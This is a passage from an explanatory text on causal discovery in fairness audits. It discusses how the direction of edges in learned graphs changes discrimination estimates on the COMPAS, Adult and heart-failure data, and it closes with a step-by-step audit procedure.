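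The evidence weakens quickly as the effects get smaller. If 80% of men from cities, 60% of rural men, 40% of women from cities and 20% of rural women got professional jobs, the advantage would shrink from 32.0 points to 1.1. An auditor couldn't rely much on such a small advantage, even though region and sex would still substantially affect who gets a professional job.

Fit can also rule out combinations of arrows without determining the direction of any single edge. On COMPAS, Binkytė and colleagues obtained a PC graph with undirected edges between race and age and between race and sex. Directing both edges towards race would create a v-structure that isn't in the learned equivalence class, so the independences exclude that combination but leave the other three open.

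Assumptions about the form of each effect can provide further evidence. In *Combining Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model with Logistic Regression Model*, Li and Shimizu (2018) use LiNGAM's equations for continuous variables and logistic equations for binary ones, then choose the graph with the best BIC. In tests on random four-variable graphs, the method recovered the whole graph about 80% of the time from only 100 samples when given the true skeleton, but needed much more data without it.

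Li and Shimizu generated their data from the same kind of equations that their method assumes, so these results don't show how it would perform on Adult. The mathematical evidence is stronger. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that the full joint distribution identifies the graph in a closely related model, where continuous variables have non-Gaussian noise and two-valued variables have logistic noise. The proof applies only if the data have that form.

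Mishra and Mitra (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Mixed Ordinal and Exponential Family Causal DAGs*, prove a similar result for edges between an ordered category, such as education level, and a variable such as a count of hours. The category must have at least three levels and the other variable at least three possible values. Their model also assumes a particular form for each effect, no hidden common causes and no selection. When the second variable has only two values, as sex usually does, they construct cases where both directions produce exactly the same data, however many levels the category has. The result could therefore help orient an edge between education and hours, but it doesn't guarantee an answer for sex and education.

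Experimental data can distinguish between graphs that observational data can't. Suppose an employer randomly assigns 500 workers to long shifts and 500 to short ones, and 50% and 30%, respectively, later have high incomes. Random assignment stops income from affecting hours, so a graph with income → hours as its only edge predicts no difference between the groups. BIC is about 35 points lower for hours → income. In an ordinary survey with the same percentages, the two graphs would have the same BIC.

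### When time order makes the fit worse

An arrow that time order requires can lower the model's fit. Suppose that 75% of men and 25% of women work long hours, the same percentages have technical jobs, and hours and job type are unrelated within each sex. The true graph is long hours ← sex → technical job. A survey team then sets a quota of 250 interviews for each of the four combinations of hours and job type.

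In this sample, men make up 90% of people with both long hours and technical jobs, 50% of people with only one of these, and 10% of people with neither. These figures are the same as in the professional jobs example, with the variables renamed. PC would draw long hours → sex ← technical job, and BIC would be 32.0 points lower for this impossible graph than for the true one. The quotas have removed the association between hours and job type that the true graph predicts.

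The auditor should still keep the arrows pointing out of sex, but should also explain the 32 points, which in this case come from selection. In the population, 31% of people have both long hours and technical jobs, 19% have only long hours, 19% have only technical jobs, and 31% have neither. Weighting the sample to match these shares restores the missing association and the evidence for the true graph.

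A failed independence test can produce the same conflict, but the loss of fit is usually small. In the earlier example of 3,000 records, sex had a correlation of 0.4 with marriage and 0.1 with government work, so marriage and government work should have a correlation of 0.04. If that correlation happens to be zero in the sample, PC draws both arrows into sex. With linear equations, reversing both arrows would then raise BIC by only about 6 points. If sex had a correlation of 0.4 with each variable, the same reversal would raise BIC by about 110 points, but chance would almost never produce a sample in which marriage and government work were uncorrelated. A large rise in BIC from obeying time order is therefore a reason to look for an explanation other than sampling error.

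Another possibility is that an unmeasured variable makes people more likely to work long hours and less likely to have technical jobs, cancelling the association that sex creates. The auditor can represent this with a two-headed arrow between hours and job type while keeping sex a root. The fit will improve, but every pair of the three variables is now joined, so the graph would fit any data on them perfectly. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the hidden cause exists, and the auditor needs an independent reason to believe in it.

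Ghai and Mueller report the colour of the bar for the edges they directed, but not for the two arrows they reversed. The result of reversing marital status → gender would have been more informative than all seven green bars, because a large rise in BIC would have suggested a problem with the data or the rest of the graph, perhaps the sampling bias they later suspected.

### Editing until the indicator approves

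BIC's penalty offers limited protection against a user who keeps editing the graph until the indicator shows an improvement. With 1,000 people, an edge between two unrelated two-valued variables has slightly less than a 1% chance of lowering BIC. But ten unrelated variables have 45 possible edges between them, so in about one dataset in three, at least one false edge would lower BIC, and a user who tries every edge would probably find it.

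The effects an auditor calculates from the chosen graph are also less reliable. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) reports simulations that used the same data to learn a graph with GES and to estimate effects. With five variables, the confidence intervals missed the target effect too often when samples were small, and with ten variables they did so even with 10,000 records. GES follows fixed rules, so these errors arose without anyone favouring a particular answer. A person who edits the graph by hand has more freedom to search, and no simple formula can correct for that.

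Splitting the data before starting is still the safest remedy. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for this problem, explains that splitting works even if the analyst explores the first part without a fixed plan. It therefore suits a tool like D-BIAS, whose users can't specify all their edits in advance. The drawback is that neither part contains all the records. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* proposes adding random noise to the graph search instead, and found that this produced better graphs than splitting as the number of variables grew. But the analyst has to build the noise into the search procedure, so this method is hard to apply to edits made by hand.

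Held-out data can reveal a false edge, but they can't show which of two equivalent graphs is right. If an auditor fits sex → hours and hours → sex to the first half of a dataset, both graphs give each combination of sex and hours the same probability, so they will predict the second half equally well, however large it is.

Held-out data also don't correct a preference that comes from mixing linear and logit equations. If most people work 40 hours, that will be true in both halves of the data, so the second half will tend to confirm the same mistaken preference for hours → sex. The auditor can check for this by scoring hours as categories. If the preference disappears, it came from the equations, and the auditor has to choose the direction using knowledge from outside the data.

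## How much does a fairness finding depend on the directions chosen?

After using all the available data and domain knowledge, an auditor may still have several graphs that fit equally well. This is a problem only if the graphs lead to different findings. When researchers compared graphs on COMPAS and Adult, the total effect of race or sex changed in size but kept its sign. Indirect effects sometimes vanished or changed sign.

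### Four algorithms on COMPAS

Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, FCI, GES and a fourth algorithm, the Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN), on the COMPAS data. SBCN, which comes from research on discrimination, works with yes-or-no facts such as "under 25". It draws an arrow from one fact to another only if the first comes earlier and makes the second more likely. The researchers used five variables and supplied domain knowledge only by sorting them into three tiers, with race, sex and age in the first, prior convictions in the second, and reoffending within two years in the third.

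They classed age and sex as redlining variables and prior convictions as an explaining variable. An effect that runs only through age or sex therefore counts as indirect discrimination, while any path that includes prior convictions counts as explained. Treating prior convictions as explaining is debatable, because heavier policing of one group would give its members more convictions for the same conduct.

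The estimates compare non-white with white defendants. On this scale, 0.01 is one percentage point, and a positive figure means that non-white defendants do worse. PC left the edges race − age and race − sex undirected, which allows the three graphs described earlier:

| Race–age edge | Race–sex edge | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| race → age | race → sex | 0.096 |
| race → age | sex → race | −0.018 |
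| age → race | race → sex | −0.064 |

The first and third graphs differ in the direction of one arrow, which changes the finding from 9.6 points of discrimination against non-white defendants to 6.4 points in their favour. With GES, the figure was 0.084 if race affects both age and sex, −0.018 if race affects age but sex affects race, and zero if age affects race. FCI and SBCN gave zero because their graphs had no path from race to reoffending through age or sex alone.

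The total effect varied less, from 0.050 to 0.125. The higher figure is the raw gap, which PC and GES both give when nothing affects race. The lower one comes from a version of the FCI graph in which age and sex are both confounders. The algorithms also differed on direct discrimination, since PC and FCI included an edge between race and reoffending but GES and SBCN did not. Choosing directions more carefully would not resolve this difference, because it concerns whether the edge exists.

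Binkytė and colleagues describe the change from 0.096 to −0.064 as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses once the analyst holds another variable constant. But −0.064 looks too far from zero. Sex is the only redlining variable in that graph. Most non-white defendants are Black, and the share of men differs by only about five percentage points between Black and white defendants. Even if every man and no woman reoffended, the effect through sex could be only about 0.05. It should also be slightly positive, because men reoffend more often than women. The estimation method may partly explain the figure. A cautious reading is that reversing the race–age edge takes indirect discrimination from 0.096 to somewhere near zero, which is still enough to change an audit's conclusion.

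### Making race a root

An auditor who applies the rule that nothing later in life can cause a person's race will direct both edges away from race. Only the first graph in the table fits this rule, so the audit gives a single result, a total effect of 0.125 with indirect discrimination of 0.096.

But in this graph, being non-white makes a defendant younger and more likely to be male, which is implausible. The other two graphs are no better, since each has one of these arrows and an arrow into race. PC's equivalence class therefore contains no plausible graph. The tiers could not rule out these arrows because race, age and sex were in the same tier.

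Making race a root even makes the mistake look certain, because under Zuo and colleagues' theorem about roots, age and sex change from possible descendants of race to definite ones.

The auditor can instead use the two-headed arrows introduced earlier, race ↔ age and race ↔ sex. No causal path then runs from race through age or sex, so indirect discrimination of this kind is zero. To estimate the total effect, the auditor adjusts for age and sex, as in the FCI graph that gave 0.050. The total effect falls by more than half, although the auditor still accepts that nothing in adult life can change a person's race. (Adjusting for age and sex doesn't remove any other bias that arrest creates.)

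### Sex and income in Adult

For the Adult dataset, Binkytė and colleagues used 32,561 records and seven variables. They put age and sex in the first tier, education and marital status in the second, and type of employer, working hours and income in the last. They classed age and marital status as redlining variables and education as an explaining variable. Positive figures now mean that women do worse.

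Again, the algorithms left the edge between two first-tier variables undirected, this time age and sex:

| Estimate | Algorithm | age → sex | sex → age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | GES | 0.157 | 0.196 |
| Indirect discrimination | PC and FCI | −0.003 | 0.184 |
| Explained effect | GES | 0 | −0.027 |

An edge between sex and age is impossible in either direction, because age can't change a person's sex and sex can't change a person's date of birth. If the two are associated only because of who is in the dataset, the auditor should adjust for age, which gives a total effect of 0.157. Without that adjustment, the figure is 0.196, the raw gap in this file. Audits that use other subsets of Adult start from slightly different gaps. The two figures differ by about 0.04, and both are large.

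The estimate of indirect discrimination is far more sensitive. In the PC and FCI graphs, changing age → sex to sex → age raises it from about zero to almost the whole gap. The algorithms also disagree when that arrow is fixed. With age → sex, the lowest GES estimate is 0.119, compared with −0.003 for PC and FCI. The only path from sex to income in the GES graph then runs through marital status, and that path counts as discrimination. PC and FCI also found paths through education, which count as explained. Neither figure is a good estimate for American workers, because much of the association between sex and marital status in Adult comes from how its compilers selected or coded the records.

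In the study by Binkytė and colleagues, only SBCN drew an arrow directly from sex to income. When Zanna and colleagues ran PC and GES on Adult in 2026, both algorithms drew that arrow. Zanna and colleagues included variables that the first study had left out, such as occupation and family relationship, and reported no tiers. So the finding on direct discrimination changed even though the algorithms and the source of the data were the same.

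Zanna and colleagues sorted the possible paths from each sensitive attribute to income into visible, absent and unresolved, but did not estimate any effects. In the GES graph, for example, the path from race is absent, and in the FCI graph the paths from sex are unresolved. Somebody summarising a technical report for managers can easily turn "we found no path from race with this method" into "race does not affect income".

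### Heart failure and simulated neighbours

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* compares learned graphs with one that a medical expert helped to draw. The data cover 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. The expert's graph joins 27 pairs of variables. GES found six of these pairs, PC and FCI seven each, and LiNGAM ten.

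The researchers estimated effects for only two graphs, the expert's and FCI's. The direct effect of gender was −6.9 points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with FCI's, and the indirect effect was −4.5 and +5.0, respectively. These reversals mean little because the standard deviations for the expert's graph were above 39 points. The expert's graph also contains cycles, which a standard causal graph cannot have.

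Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs, but every other variable changed from a mediator to a confounder in the FCI version. That change is almost certainly wrong for smoking and blood chemistry, since neither can affect a patient's gender. An auditor who had entered this knowledge at the start would have avoided much of the disagreement.

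In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined whether common advice for building fair models still works when the graph changes. They learned a CPDAG for each of six datasets, listed the graphs each CPDAG allowed, and fitted equations to each graph. From these equations they generated artificial datasets, discarded records that looked unlike the originals, and trained models on the rest. They then used a search program to look for two similar datasets on which the same advice had opposite results. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a model correctly predicts success for people who do succeed.

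On the Adult dataset, GES left the edge between gender and occupation undirected. When the edge ran from gender to occupation, leaving other variables out of the model could raise the gap by 15 points or lower it by 13, depending on the variables, but when the edge was reversed, leaving variables out always lowered the gap. Monjezi and colleagues also tested two methods that adjust a finished model's decisions to make them fairer. Across 15 combinations of dataset and model, one method gave consistent results in five and the other in two.

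This is good evidence that fairness methods are fragile, but weak evidence that the direction of an arrow matters. Equivalent graphs can generate the same data, and the measure of unfairness depends only on the data and the model, so reversing the arrow would have made no difference if the equations had been flexible and well fitted. The differences must therefore come from the form of the equations, from random variation in their weights, or from a search for extreme cases. In some of the conflicting pairs, both datasets came from the same graph with different weights. Causal effects, however, can differ between two graphs that generate identical data.

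### Reporting a range

The simplest response is to calculate the effect under every remaining graph and report the lowest and highest values, as Binkytė and colleagues did, describing this as bounding the discrimination. But the range is sure to include the true value only if the true graph is among those remaining, and for COMPAS the true graph was not among them.

A large class may contain too many graphs to list. For the total effect, the auditor needs only the possible sets of parents of the sensitive attribute, because adjusting for its parents removes confounding. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut. In a CPDAG, any group of variables joined to the attribute by undirected edges can be its additional parents if every two of them are joined to each other, since two unjoined parents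 would form a new v-structure. In PC's COMPAS graph, age and sex are not joined, so the possible sets are no parents, age alone and sex alone. After adding domain knowledge, the auditor must also rule out sets that would create a cycle.

Li and colleagues use these sets to train prediction models. For each set, they estimate how much the sensitive attribute affects the model's predictions, and they adjust the model to reduce the largest of these effects. This protects against the worst case, but that case may come from an absurd graph, such as one in which race changes a person's age. Removing such graphs first avoids losing accuracy to guard against an impossible effect.

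Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, show that the sensitive attribute's total effect on the predictions of a model that uses all the variables has a single value exactly when no undirected edge touches the attribute. There is then no range to report, even if other edges are undirected. When an undirected edge does touch the attribute, they list the possible directions and average the unfairness over them.

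Averaging estimates from different graphs can mislead an audit, because positive and negative estimates cancel. The three PC estimates for COMPAS average 0.005, which suggests almost no indirect discrimination, although none of the three estimates is close to zero. Zuo and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging absolute values, which gives 0.059 but no longer shows which group is worse off.

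Another option is to give better-fitting graphs more weight. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) mentions a recent fairness method that does this. Weights can help when the graphs come from different equivalence classes, but graphs within one class all have the same BIC, so weights based on BIC would be equal.

The auditor can also list the definite and possible descendants of the sensitive attribute. In the Adult graphs, age would be a possible descendant of sex. Readers could then see that the range depends on a variable that sex can't affect.

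### Allowing for errors in the learned graph

The range of audit results across one equivalence class doesn't account for mistakes in learning that class. To address this, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, draw many random samples from the data, learn a CPDAG from each, and repeat the audit under every graph that each CPDAG allows. The audit measures how often a model's prediction would change if a person belonged to the other group.

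The first test used simulated data in which the sensitive attribute affects two features that a logistic regression model uses. With no domain knowledge, changing the attribute changed an average of 21% of the model's negative predictions, with a 95% interval over the graphs from 0% to 60%. Placing the attribute first in the causal order raised the average to 58%, with an interval from 50% to 67%. The first average was low because it included graphs in which the attribute affects nothing.

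Incorrect domain knowledge can narrow the interval just as effectively. When Valério and colleagues instead forbade the arrow from the attribute to the first feature, the figure fell to 0.4%, with an interval from 0% to 7%. Their results imply that this arrow was in the true graph. An auditor who made the same mistake would confidently report that the model was fair.

The COMPAS analysis put race, age and sex in the first tier and forbade any edge between them. This leaves out real associations, but it means that changing a defendant's race doesn't change their age or sex. The analysis found 352 graphs and tested three models that did not use race as an input. Each model predicted that some white defendants would not reoffend. If these defendants had been Black, the prediction would have changed for 42% of them with one model, 29% with another and 27% with the third.

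The interval for the first model ran from 41.7% to 42.3%, and the interval for the second was a single value. This precision is a strength, but it can also mislead. The intervals cover only disagreement among the graphs that the researchers allowed, and none of those graphs allows for a missing important variable.

Valério and colleagues also measured how much the graphs disagreed about each edge, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Adult, adding a time order raised the disagreement from 0.50 to 0.67, although it made the fairness results more consistent. They suggest that such a rise means the data don't support the added knowledge. That seems wrong here, because the main effect of the order was to forbid impossible arrows that the algorithm had drawn with confidence. (The same table reports 29 different CPDAGs from ten samples, which can't be right, so its other figures call for some caution.)

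### Testing for hidden causes

Sensitivity analysis shows how far an assumption would have to fail before the finding changed. The analyst chooses a measure of the failure, such as the strength of an unmeasured cause, and recalculates the result as that measure increases.

In the earlier example of working hours, men were ten points more likely than women with the same hours to have a high income. Suppose that good health raises the chance of a high income by 20 points, and that women are 15 points more likely to be healthy than men who work the same hours. This ten-point gap then understates the direct effect by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. The direct effect would be 13 points, and the effect through hours would be six points of the 19-point total gap rather than nine.

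To explain the whole ten points, an unmeasured factor would have to favour men. For example, it could raise the chance of a high income by 40 points and be 25 points more common among men than among women with the same hours. This calculation assumes the factor raises the chance equally for women and men. An auditor can report this combination and let readers judge whether such a factor is likely. Valério and colleagues describe a more general method by Kilbertus and others (2019), which keeps the graph fixed and varies how strongly its hidden causes are related.

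Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, apply the same idea to three other problems. The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters, some people may be missing from the data, or the organisation's own policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank charges one group higher interest and so makes default more likely. (Zanna and colleagues cite this work as evidence about unobserved confounding, but it doesn't test that.)

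All 14 benchmark datasets that Fawkes and colleagues examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. They then trained a model on the Adult dataset to have equal error rates for both groups, and calculated how unequal the true rates could be. If up to 5% of the outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the upper limit on the disparity reached the largest value possible.

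This is a worst case, in which the errors fall where they distort the result most. An auditor who knows something about the errors can narrow the limits. For COMPAS, it may be reasonable to assume that everyone recorded as reoffending really did, and that the only errors are offences police missed. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding others, which shows how much the result depends on each one.

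### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues propose a short document, the Causal Card, to accompany any causal claim about fairness. It has six fields:

- the decision and the exact claim
- the graph or graphs, and where they came from
- the assumptions that matter, and what the data leave out
- whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives
- the status of the claim: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
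- what the organisation will do as a result

Each status applies to a single claim, because the same graphs may support one claim well and another badly. The three labels have no numerical thresholds. Zanna and colleagues enter "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" on their card for the Adult dataset because no sensitive attribute had a fully directed path to income in all three graphs.

Binkytė and colleagues' results for COMPAS could be labelled like this:

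| Claim | Results | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| The total effect of race is to the disadvantage of non-white defendants | 0.050 to 0.125 | Stable across these graphs |
| Race affects reoffending through age or sex | −0.064 to 0.096 | Assumption-sensitive |
| Race affects reoffending directly | Two algorithms draw the arrow and two do not | Unresolved |

The second claim is assumption-sensitive because the answer becomes zero once the auditor accepts that race doesn't change anyone's age or sex. Domain knowledge of this kind doesn't settle the third claim. Even the first claim's label needs a qualification on the card, because all the graphs come from the same arrest records and share any bias in them.

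Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards well. A card could also become a formality, with auditors copying the same cautious phrases from one audit to the next. Requiring the auditor to name the assumption that would change the finding makes such copying harder.

### Do wide ranges leave decision-makers without an answer?

A regulator has to decide whether to investigate, and a company has to decide whether to use its model. An estimate of somewhere between −6 and 10 points is of little use to either. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that audits exist because institutions need decisions. They also point out that an organisation may play down uncertainty to get a system approved, or emphasise it to put off fixing one.

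A decision rarely needs an exact number. Suppose a regulator investigates any total effect above ten points. Both GES estimates for Adult, 15.7 and 19.6, are over the limit, so the direction of the edge between age and sex doesn't change the decision. The range for COMPAS, from 5.0 to 12.5 points, includes the limit, so the auditor next has to settle how age and sex are related to race. With two-headed arrows the estimate is 5.0, and anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to challenge.

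The objection is stronger when an auditor includes every graph that the data allow. Graphs in which income changes a person's sex widen the range of findings without adding real uncertainty. Leaving them out is better than reporting the full range or picking one graph for convenience.

Some ranges will stay wide. An auditor who then chose a single graph would get a definite figure, but another auditor could get the opposite one from the same data. The organisation can still run an experiment, such as sending out matched applications, or collect the missing variable. Zanna and colleagues argue that uncertainty may justify extra precaution where the possible harm is serious. A lender could, for example, have staff review refusals while the question remains open. Zanna and colleagues add that a failure to establish unfairness under one graph should never be presented as evidence that the system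 is fair.

### A procedure for the audit

The auditor can limit the influence of convenient choices by working in a fixed order.

1. **Write down the knowledge before seeing any measure of fit.** This includes the tiers, the forbidden arrows, and which mediators count as redlining or explaining. It should also cover pairs in the same tier, such as race and age, since those edges caused most of the trouble above. A dated copy lets others check that the knowledge came first.

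2. **Set aside part of the data at random.** Valério and colleagues, for instance, learned their graphs from 80% of the records and measured the models' predictions on the other 20%. An auditor can use the second part to test the graph as well.

3. **Learn the graph and log every edit with its reason.** An entry might read: "PC left race − age undirected. Replaced with race ↔ age, because neither affects the other and arrest rates differ by age and race. Indirect discrimination through age is now zero." Recording how each edit changes the estimated effect makes it easy to find the few edits that matter.

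4. **Test the finished graph on the held-out data.** If a test fails, the auditor reports the failure. Any repair to the graph needs fresh data for its own test.

5. **Report the range.** The auditor calculates the effect under every graph that remains, and under graphs from at least one other algorithm. The report names the edge responsible for the lowest and highest values, gives the sampling error for each, and states how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change the finding.

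An auditor could report the Adult estimates above as follows: "Women are about 20 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income, or about 16 points after adjusting for age. Estimates of the part that runs through marital status range from zero to 12 points, depending on whether the graph also includes paths through education. We could not determine whether sex has a direct effect."
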